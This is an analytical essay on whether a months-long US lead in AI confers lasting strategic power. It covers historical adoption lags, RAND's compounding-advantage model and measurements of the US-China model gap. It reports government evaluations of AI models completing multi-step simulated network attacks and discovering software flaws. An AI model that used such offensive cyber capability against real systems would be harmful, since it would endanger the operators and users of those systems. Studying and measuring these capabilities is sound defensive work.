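Russia is the clearest example of a country that led in invention but lagged in adoption. In 1904, during its war with Japan, the Russian military jammed the radio transmissions of Japanese battleships, which was the first use of electronic countermeasures in combat. Russia did this before Britain, Germany or the United States despite having a weak electrical industry, but it still lost the war.

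Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, a Russian army invaded East Prussia with almost no means of communication. One of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of manual Morse machines. Operators didn't know how to encrypt their messages, so German commanders could read detailed Russian marching orders. Germany took about 100,000 prisoners. George Back, a former chief signal officer in the US Army, and the historian George Thompson blamed the defeat largely on the lack of signal communication.

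Russia's military paid for electrical research, trained scientists, tested equipment and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. It excelled in some areas. Its electric mines had damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to study at the Russian Mine School. But Russia had few such pools of skilled people, and its companies relied on foreign suppliers for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. When war cut off these imports, Russian industry could not make replacements. In 1930, Russia was only just reaching the electricity output per person that Britain had in 1910.

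Ding and Dafoe conclude that an armed force benefits more from a general-purpose technology if it can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. They call this the industrial dependency hypothesis. Civilian companies have far more uses for electricity or AI than armed forces do, so they attract most of the money and talent. Fiske complained that sailors who became proficient in electricity kept leaving the US Navy for civilian jobs. A military that wants trained electricians in every unit therefore needs a country that produces many of them.

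An obvious alternative explanation is that Russia was poor and badly governed, and would have struggled with any new technology. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which entered service in the same period and were at least as disruptive, but had very few civilian uses. Here Russia came much closer to Britain. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War, and its Bars and Morzh classes matched the best foreign designs. A submarine force needed fairly few specialists, while electrifying an army required basic skills almost everywhere.

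This comparison is ingenious, but it is weak evidence. It concerns the quality of the submarines, and Britain had many more of them. Russia also depended on Germany for submarine engines, so even its submarines suffered from industrial weakness at home. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single historical case supports only limited conclusions. Still, the comparison makes general backwardness a less complete explanation for Russia's failure, because the same navy, under the same tsar, did reasonably well with a technology that required less from the wider economy.

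The history of electricity also includes an example that fits the theory less well. In 1917 British codebreakers read a secret German telegram offering Mexico an alliance, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war. Britain's strong electrical industry helped make this possible, but a small group of specialists produced one of the largest political effects of the war without waiting for every regiment to master radio. A government with a few months' lead in AI would hope for a similarly narrow use with a very large effect. Ding and Dafoe's theory is about the sum of a technology's uses and does not exclude such a case.

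### Money, organisation and the aircraft carrier

Political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on what it requires of the states adopting it. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which summarises his 2010 book of the same name, a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. Expensive innovations that require little reorganisation favour rich states, while cheap ones that require a lot favour newer or more flexible forces, which have fewer habits and careers to protect. Very few states will adopt an innovation that is both expensive and disruptive.

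Aircraft carriers required both a lot of money and major organizational change. Britain built the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918. Carriers were too expensive for most navies, but the leading navies differed in how they used them rather than in what they could afford. Using carriers well meant letting aircraft do the work of battleships, and promoting officers who understood aviation in a profession built around big guns. For most of the years between the wars, the Royal Air Force controlled the British navy's aircraft, and the navy used carriers mainly to help battleships find and slow the enemy. The American and Japanese navies trained to launch large air attacks from several carriers together. By 1942 their carriers were fighting the decisive battles of the Pacific, and Britain had fallen behind them in carrier warfare.

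The tank followed a similar course on land. Britain first sent tanks into battle in September 1916, on the Somme. In May 1940 Germany used them to break through the French front and defeat France in six weeks, although the Allies had at least as many tanks, some of them better armoured. Germany had concentrated its tanks in armoured divisions with radios, motorised infantry and close air support. It had also adopted a doctrine, an agreed way of fighting that guided the force's training and organisation. Britain had been years ahead in using tanks, but by 1940 it had no advantage left.

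These cases all involve adoption lags many times longer than the present American technical lead. With lags that long, an ordinary difference in how quickly two bureaucracies adopt new technology can outweigh the technical lead. Suppose one state is seven months ahead in building models and takes five years to adopt them, while its rival takes seven years. The leader's forces are 31 months ahead in the field (7 + 84 − 60 = 31), but only seven of those months come from its better models. If the leader instead took seven years and the rival five, the leader would be 17 months behind (7 + 60 − 84 = −17).

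Horowitz and Ding disagree about what happens after the invention. Like Ding, Horowitz (2018) compares AI to enabling technologies such as the combustion engine and electricity in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. But Horowitz thought AI could spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gaps between them if companies kept driving it forward and military programs stayed close to civilian ones. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he again expects the advantage of being first to be limited in most applications because AI is a general-purpose technology. He allows for exceptions, such as when only military laboratories develop a use or only the richest countries can pay for the computing.

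Ding and Dafoe answer that a laggard may get the algorithm quickly and still take decades to use it well in its military, as Russia did with electricity. Both sides therefore agree that a brief lead in invention is worth little by itself. Horowitz thinks this because others soon obtain the technology, while Ding and Dafoe think it because no state, including the leader, can absorb the technology quickly.

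### How far the theory reaches

Ding told the Senate that his argument was about economic growth and had "less bearing" on other ways in which AI could affect national security, a limit that people who cite him in debates about military AI often leave out. He said that for military power, it may be right to pay more attention to who innovates first. He added that diffusion still matters there, because an armed force can be the first to field an advanced system and then be slow to adopt it in all its branches.

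The Senate testimony therefore only partly supports the view. Ding's main cases explain which country had the most productive economy after 30 or 40 years, so they do not bear on whether a state could sabotage a rival's weapons programme within months. *Engines of Power* comes closer to military questions, with one case and a theory of overall military effectiveness.

Daniel Drezner, another of the Asia Policy reviewers, accepts that Ding is right about the past but doubts that the theory is much use now. He argues that it is hard to know in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. If the effects take decades, the outcome of a contest may already be set before any leader notices, and elected politicians have little reason to act that far ahead. Ding replied that researchers can identify likely candidates early, for example by counting how many different kinds of patent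 mention a technology. He added that his job was to find the answer, and that using it was up to politicians.

AI is more likely than most technologies to be general-purpose, so Drezner's doubt about predicting which technologies will be matters little here. His point about time matters more, because leaders who think in months will be drawn to whatever a new model can do immediately, even if Ding is right that training engineers would eventually bring them more power.

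Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask Ding to explain what makes a training system effective, since judging it by whether the technology spread would be circular. Ding concedes that he does not specify the institutions precisely. He suggests that decentralised systems may adapt better to new demands for skills, a hypothesis for others to test. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why a country succeeded than for deciding what a defence ministry should build.

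### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that it might drive its own diffusion. Ding did not address this question in his reply, although it is the most serious challenge to applying his history to AI.

AI may spread faster than electricity did, partly because it is easier to deliver. Electricity needed power stations, cables and motors before anybody could use it. A language model reaches anyone with a computer and a connection, which is how the Pentagon's GenAI.mil could spread so quickly. More importantly, AI, unlike electricity, can do engineering work. In Ding's theory, a technology spreads slowly because each factory, ministry or brigade needs skilled engineers to adapt it, and they are scarce. If an AI agent can connect a model to an old database, rewrite the software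 around it, prepare the security paperwork and teach the staff, that shortage shrinks. The country with the best models might then also have the best supply of engineers, and a lead in invention would produce a lead in adoption.

Easy delivery alone was not enough for widespread adoption in 2023. Ding told the Senate that year that his preliminary research suggested China still had a large "implementation gap" in making language models cost-effective for small and medium-sized businesses. His finding predates capable AI agents, so it does not show how much of that gap they could close.

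Some obstacles to adoption would remain even with enough engineers. An AI agent might connect a model to the Pentagon's operational data, but it could not supply data rights that vendor contracts never secured. Leaders would still have to decide how many analysts a headquarters should keep, which officers lose authority, and when a captain should trust a recommendation under fire. American naval officers resisted radio for reasons that better radios would not have removed. These obstacles could weaken if leaders began letting AI make such decisions.

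AI will probably be adopted much faster than electricity was, though the speedup may be uneven. It should be greatest for software that a small team can use, for intelligence analysis or hacking, and smallest for changes that involve whole armed forces. A lead of a few months would then be more useful for small-team work than the history of electricity suggests, but not much more useful for changing whole armed forces.

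### Why slow adoption can still leave a rival behind for decades

Ding and Dafoe reject the idea that states that fall behind inevitably catch up. Slow adoption gives a rival more time, but the rival needs engineers, companies and training to use that time. Russia, for example, had its first military successes with electricity in the 1850s but was still far behind Britain in 1914.

The theory therefore suggests that a state is unlikely to win quickly in the months before a rival matches its new model, but that whichever side adopts AI more widely could gain a large advantage later. Ding thinks that side will probably be the United States. In his reply to the reviewers, he criticised American policymakers for fixating on stopping innovations from leaking to China. He would rather they stopped turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

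## The view that a short lead brings limited gains unless it compounds

Ding's history is consistent with a small team benefiting quickly from a new technology, as British codebreakers did in 1917. People who take a middle position expect a state a few months ahead to gain something from AI in work that needs only software. But they think most of the benefit would fade as its rival caught up, and that the lead would bring lasting power only if it compounded.

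### Work that needs only software

AI research, intelligence analysis and cyber espionage need no new factories, vehicles or weapons, so a better model could improve them within months. AI research has the shortest adoption lag because a company can use a new model to help develop its successor as soon as training ends, before any customer has access and without waiting for government approval. This gives the company a better model, but the state still has to turn that model into power over a rival.

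Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read. An agency that had already connected a model to its files could swap in a better one and have it translate, summarise and search the backlog within weeks. The benefit of being ahead would be modest, because it consists only of what the new model finds that an older one would have missed. The model could not find what the agency never collected, analysts would have to check the results, and somebody would have to act on them.

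Cyber espionage, or breaking into computers to steal information, can bring gains that outlast the lead, because a state keeps the documents it stole even after its rival builds an equally good model.

### Why cyber operations take time

Finding a software flaw is only the start of an operation. Attackers also need a way into their target's network, which may not run that software. Once inside, spies have to find the few machines that hold what they want, while saboteurs have to learn how the target's equipment works and what its operators would do if it failed. Both have to stay hidden throughout, which is easier if they are patient.

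*The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, explains the delays. Attackers want speed, a strong effect and control over that effect, but gaining more of one usually means losing some of the others. Maschmeyer tested the idea on Russia's operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. They had spent months preparing inside the power companies' networks, but engineers restored power within hours by operating the equipment manually. In June 2017, Russia released NotPetya, malicious software that destroyed data across Ukraine. It did far more damage, but it also spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

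Max Smeets, another scholar of cyber conflict, argues in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyberweapons are also perishable. An attack that relies on a software flaw stops working once the software's maker fixes the flaw and the target installs the fix. A state that stockpiled flaws during a short lead might find many of them useless by the time it wanted to use them.

Better AI should ease some of these limits. It can search for flaws and write code much faster than people, and it might also learn how a target's equipment works faster. Maschmeyer's cases predate AI that could do such work. But attackers would still need to get into well-guarded systems, and a quickly built attack not tested on the real equipment would still be hard to control.

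### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, a recent American model, gives some idea of how long a lead in hacking lasts. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a programme to give defenders a head start. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Mythos had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

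The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first AI model to complete the whole 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI found that a later version succeeded in six of ten and also finished a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. Both networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access instead of having to break in.

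Twelve days after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence for the United States, was using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was trying to cut Anthropic off at the time. Other organisations mostly used the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. It was unclear what the NSA was doing with it, and any operation against a foreign target would be secret. If the sources were right, a spy agency can start using a model within two weeks of its announcement, though first use is far short of routine use.

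The White House also urged Anthropic not to widen access to the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A later model, Mythos 5, was under export controls for a time. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored access for some American organisations after the government approved it.

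Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. Within about three weeks, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated attack in two of ten attempts. Axios took this to mean that the defenders' head start was disappearing. But OpenAI is also American, and it gave the less restricted versions only to vetted defenders, so its success showed little about how far behind China was.

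Chinese developers took longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with the best closed models. The gap in hacking ability was four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that this gap did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump Mythos had made.

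On 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, the model completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| AI model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | February 2026 | 16 |
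| Claude Mythos Preview (US) | April 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | June 2026 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | July 2026 | 17 |
| Best American models when Kimi K3 came out | by July 2026 | 28.5 |

On this test, Kimi K3 performed about as well as the best American model had five months earlier, but American models had improved since then. It was further behind on another test, which measured how far a model could get in exploiting a known flaw. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result in 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in an average of 20. American developers seem to be maintaining a lead rather than holding one briefly before it closes.

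Moonshot released an upgraded version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. The company considers it a rival to the top American models on coding, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot had removed hacking material from the model's training because it did not want to publish a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). China's government had just proposed its own export controls on AI tools that find software flaws, so by then both the Chinese and American governments were trying to keep such tools from spreading abroad.

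The clearest gain from the American lead was defensive, and it should last, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after a rival catches up. But China uses much of the same software and benefits from many of the same repairs. Each repair also removes a flaw that American spies might have used, so a government cannot fully use the same discovery for both defense and offense.

### How a lead could feed on itself

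Stealing a document or repairing a flaw brings a one-time gain. But if the leader could use its gains to improve its AI, and use the better AI to gain more, even a small lead might keep growing. Sytsma (2026) works out the conditions for this in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that compounds until the follower can no longer catch up.

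Sytsma models two economies in a world that has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean AI able to do every task that people can do. The leader can be ahead of the follower in four ways:

- technology, or how productive its AI and other methods of production are;
- deployment, or how much of the economy's work AI does;
- hardware, or the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI;
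- capital, or the other machines, buildings and equipment available per person.

Better technology makes AI worth using in more places, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology. Both raise income, which pays for more capital and hardware, and more hardware allows more deployment. But the gap between the economies narrows as the follower copies technology, the leader runs out of new uses for AI, and other countries build their own chip factories and data centres.

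The simplest version of the RAND model assumes plentiful hardware and quick investment. If *x* is the technology gap and *z* is the deployment gap, both on a logarithmic scale, they change each year like this once any initial head start is over:

change in *x* = λₓ*x* + β*z*

change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ_z*z*

Here β is the strength of learning from deployment, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases deployment. The two λ terms describe what each gap would do by itself. If both are negative, so that each gap would fade if left alone, the lead still grows when

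βρ > λₓλ_z

The lead grows when technology and deployment reinforce each other more strongly than catching up shrinks the gaps. Suppose each gap would fade on its own at a rate of 20 percent a year, so that both λ terms are −0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the economies return to parity. If both are 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the gaps grow.

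This condition does not depend on the size of the initial lead. In the same circumstances, a small lead and a large one either both grow or both fade, although if they grow, the large one reaches any given size sooner. A government therefore learns little about whether its lead will last from the number of months alone.

Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion as a positive λₓ, where better AI speeds up its own improvement. A technology gap then widens by itself, no matter how weak the other feedback is.

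A hardware shortage at first holds the leader back, because the leader cannot run as much AI as it would like. But the leader also has more income to spend on chips and data centres. If it reinvests enough of that income and learns enough from the extra deployment, the shortage widens the leader's advantage, because only the richer economy can afford to overcome it. Slow investment in other kinds of capital delays this widening but does not necessarily prevent it.

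### What the simulations found

Nobody knows how strong these feedback effects would be, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let capital adjust either quickly or slowly. The head start, which is not the same as a technical lead, is a period in which the leader has outside advantages in technology, deployment and hardware. These advantages fade afterwards.

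Sytsma's test for extreme dominance was whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within the 20 years.

| Length of head start | Runs ending in a hundredfold gap, fast capital | Runs ending in a hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Even a three-month head start often led to a hundredfold gap. In about a fifth of runs the conditions favoured a return to parity, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start. In the rest they favoured the leader, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's.

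These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so roughly five-eighths of the runs, or about 2,500, had a positive λₓ, which produces an intelligence explosion. A hundredfold gap appeared in 2,024 runs, of which 1,942 had a positive λₓ. It therefore appeared in nearly four-fifths of the runs with an intelligence explosion and in only about one in 18 of the others. Sytsma is right that a lead can compound without an intelligence explosion, but in his simulations such a lead rarely produced a hundredfold gap.

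Of the 82 exceptions, 80 came from reinvesting income in hardware. The other two came from technology and deployment reinforcing each other without that reinvestment. That process usually ran short of hardware as deployment grew.

Dominance also took years. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years for runs with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years for runs without one. The fastest run with an intelligence explosion took about three years.

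Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader's income reached five times its own. One policy, which he calls full-stack denial, slows the leader's technology and restricts its hardware. At its strongest, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 12 percent of runs with an intelligence explosion and in 93 percent of those without. A weak version prevented it in 3 percent and 30 percent, respectively. The other policy, keeping the leader's AI out of foreign markets, prevented the gap in at most about a fifth of the runs in either group.

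Acting sooner helped most in runs with an intelligence explosion. In those runs, strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time when it began early, twice its success rate when it began at the fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that early, weak action does more than late, strong action. The evidence for this is less clear in the runs without an intelligence explosion, of which there were only about 80. There, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and the strength of denial made a large difference when it began at the fivefold gap.

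A real follower might not have these tools. Denial depends largely on restricting a rival's supply of advanced chips, and the United States and its allies now have far more control over that supply than China does. The United States could use chip controls to keep its lead from shrinking, but China could not easily use them to stop an American lead from growing.

### What the RAND model assumes

Sytsma's most important assumption is that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, so a shortage of workers never limits the gains from adding more AI. Sytsma also assumes that AGI works reliably and stays under human control, and that each economy uses it where it is most useful.

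Together these assumptions remove much of the adoption problem. The engineers Ding describes would no longer be scarce, because AI could do their work. The RAND model also leaves out captains who distrust an update and officials who take 18 months to approve one. It allows deployment to take time, but Sytsma used smartphones, which went from 10 to 50 percent adoption in four years, to set how fast a follower closes the deployment gap. Factories took much longer to adopt electric motors.

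In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption that AI can fully replace human workers. If it cannot, and people still do most of the work, deploying more AI adds less to output and has weaker feedback effects. These effects strengthen as AI takes over more of the work. A decisive economic advantage remains possible, but its timing would probably change.

The results also depend on the assumed speed of copying. Even at the fastest rate in the simulations, copying alone would take about 2.3 years to halve a technology gap. Chinese developers have matched particular American AI models much faster. The two measures are not directly comparable, because Sytsma's technology gap covers a whole economy's methods of production. But if AGI made those methods as easy to copy as AI models are now, more of the simulated leads would fade.

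Brian Jackson, also at RAND, gives a reason to doubt that deployment would be reliable. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he argues that the benefits of AI would arrive over many years and that accidents, misuse and disruption would offset some of them. A country that adopted AI later but handled these risks better could overtake the first adopter. His scenarios are hypothetical, so it is unclear how large the losses would be. Still, a leader that hurried to deploy AI everywhere could make more mistakes as it earned more income.

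### Ten years against seven months

Even with these favourable assumptions, the median time for an intelligence explosion to produce a hundredfold gap was about 17 times American models' average lead of seven months. The fastest runs took about five times that lead. Sytsma also measures these times from a point when AGI already exists. His results therefore give little support to the idea that a state could win outright before its rival matched a particular model.

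A compounding lead would not have to produce a victory that quickly, because it would keep growing after the rival had matched the original model. If the leader's economy became a hundred times the size of the follower's, spending a tenth of its income on hardware for one year would equal ten years of the follower's total output. But the gap would take years to grow that large, and the follower could see it widening and respond. Sytsma does not claim that a decisive economic advantage would let a state coerce its rivals, which he treats as a question of politics and deterrence.

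### When being first is worth more

Governments do not know whether a future lead will compound. In the Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) propose that the United States plan for several possible futures instead of just one. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman previously built AI systems for the government.

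They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", with impressive abilities in some areas, weaknesses in others and eventual limits on its progress. They also ask whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs and whether China is racing to build the best models. Two possible answers to each question make eight possible worlds. The first two questions have the most bearing on what a short lead is worth:

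| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | Even a narrow lead could bring lasting power | The leader has a brief window before others follow |
| AI remains bounded and jagged | The leader has time to build on its advantage | Spreading AI widely matters more than inventing it first |

Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might consider an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project if AI reaches superintelligence and catching up is hard. If AI remains bounded and is easy to copy, they would put much more weight on getting American systems into use around the world, which is close to Ding's advice. But Sytsma's hardware loop suggests that a richer country might keep pulling ahead even if rivals could copy its technology.

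The combination of superintelligence and easy copying is the hardest to judge. The leader could use its brief lead to try to stop others from following, or to strengthen its own defences and those of its allies. Project Glasswing was a small example of strengthening defences. Sullivan and Feldman add that if progress kept compounding, being first could matter more despite easy copying, because the leader would already be working on the next advance.

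China's choices affect how long any US lead would last. If China were not racing, the United States would have more time to make its systems safe and decide how to use them. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, so China could begin to challenge a comfortable US lead just when it was most valuable.

One proposal is for officials to choose the scenario they think most likely, test each policy against it, and check that the policy would not be disastrous in the others. Intelligence agencies would watch how quickly rivals reproduced new abilities and update the odds of each scenario. Policy can also change those odds. Export controls on chips can make catching up harder, although they would lose most of their value if China developed a good supply of its own.

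## How long the lead is and what closes it

Anyone can roughly measure how hard it is to catch up, because developers in both countries release many of their models for anyone to test. This is also the first point on which the three views differ. If months could be decisive, the lead has to last until AI takes over AI research. On Ding's account, its exact length hardly matters. A government that wants to use its lead needs to know how many months it has.

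### The current figures

The average lead of seven months comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and counted back to the last day when the leading American model was no better. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The longest followed the March 2023 release of OpenAI's GPT-4, which no Chinese model beat until May 2024.

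Epoch also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which only their developers can run. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. From January to May 2026, the open-weight models were four months behind on average, or eight points on the index.

The US government's testing centre found a longer gap. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. Policymakers in Washington took comfort in estimates of six to 12 months until Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That headline overstated the change, because the first American model to score higher than Kimi K3's 157.3 on Epoch's index had come out on 5 March, 4.4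 months earlier.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer to the closed frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that the model was 93 days behind on 3 December. In mid-2026, AISI had estimated the gap in hacking ability alone at four to seven months.

| Source and period | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
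| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI scores, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 months |

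### Turning points into months

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points on Raschka's index, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The Chinese model was therefore about 8 percent, or three months, behind. Percentages are a poor guide here because they depend on where a scale starts, and this one makes the gap sound much smaller than three months does. Similarly, Kimi K3 had 97 percent of the leading American model's ECI score, which means very little because the zero on that index is arbitrary.

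Months are easier to interpret, but converting points into months requires knowing how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. So:

gap in months = gap in points ÷ 14 × 12

An eight-point gap is equivalent to a lead of 6.9 months. For models without this kind of reasoning, the top score rose by only six points a year, so the same gap would have been a 16-month lead. As Kokotajlo described, the lead shrinks when progress is faster.

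Epoch nevertheless reported its eight-point gap as four months, mainly because it used a generous test for catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier frontier model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average gap grew to six months.

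Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, shows how much the estimated lead depends on whether small score differences count. On 28 May 2026 it had 151.6 points and the leading closed model had 159.4. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which gives a gap of 6.3 months. But Gemini 3 Pro was less than two points ahead, well within the margin of error. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with both Gemini 3 Pro and the next frontier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, the gap is measured from the release of the following frontier model on 5 February 2026 and shrinks to 3.7 months.

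### Why the choice of day and test matters

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so the gap changes in jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which makes the lag 52 days. Raschka counts 64 days because Moonshot did not publish the weights until 4 November. By 3 December the figure had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. For a government, 52 days is the most relevant figure, since Moonshot had the model by 23 October at the latest.

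The choice of tests can change the result even more. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used tests it had committed to in advance, some of which were not public. On these, DeepSeek's model came within a few points of the best American model in mathematics, but scored 44 percent against 78 percent on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, likewise finds that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to the public tests.

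An outdated test can also hide a lead, because a country may catch up on it just as the frontier moves to a new kind of test. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* judges that China's DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o, then the standard for frontier models, in December 2024. But OpenAI had just released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model, which scored almost ten points higher than DeepSeek V3 on Epoch's index, a lead of about eight months at the later trend.

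In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared Kimi K3 with the US frontier on two indexes. Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, and about 5.3 months behind on an early estimate of its ECI score. An armed force would use AI on problems that no developer has practised for, so results on private tests are probably the better guide to military value. On that basis, the American lead in late 2026 may be longer than the three months in Raschka's review.

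All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A government planning to use a new model needs to know how long the follower will take to match it. scaling01 estimated in July that Chinese developers would need 11 months from April to match Claude Mythos Preview, or between about six and a half and 12 and a half months if the fastest-improving ones kept up their pace. They seem to have matched it near the fast end of that range. Claude Fable 5 had about the same general ability as Mythos, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index by 23 October, six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The two analyses use different indexes, so this is only a rough check.

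### What closes a lead

Coming second has an advantage, because the leader has already shown what is possible and roughly which direction works. The follower can also learn from the leader in several more specific ways.

Anyone can read published research, so it helps the follower as much as the leader. Open weights help more, because developers can study, run and build on a finished model. American open weights offer China's leading companies less than they used to, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. Chinese open weights still spread each company's advances to other developers in China and the United States.

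Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed, so the new employer does not have to repeat them. Theft can close a gap much faster than hiring. If a spy copies a model's weights, the spy's country has the model at once and needs only enough chips to run it. A stolen training recipe takes longer to use, because the country still has to train the model.

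In distillation, the follower puts questions to the stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. This saves much of the effort of finding good training material, but the follower needs access to the stronger model, so it normally has to wait for the release. Spying and recruitment can start while the model is still secret. A government that kept a new model off the market would therefore block distillation but not spying or recruitment.

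### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

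Some of the American evidence is direct, with Anthropic repeatedly saying that it traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories. The rest is circumstantial. According to scaling01, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having fewer chips. Scaling01 considers distillation one possible reason. Another is that the index covers well-known skills that are easy to train for.

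Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's poor hacking results support the accusation. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about other subjects. But Kimi K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot had put less work into hacking.

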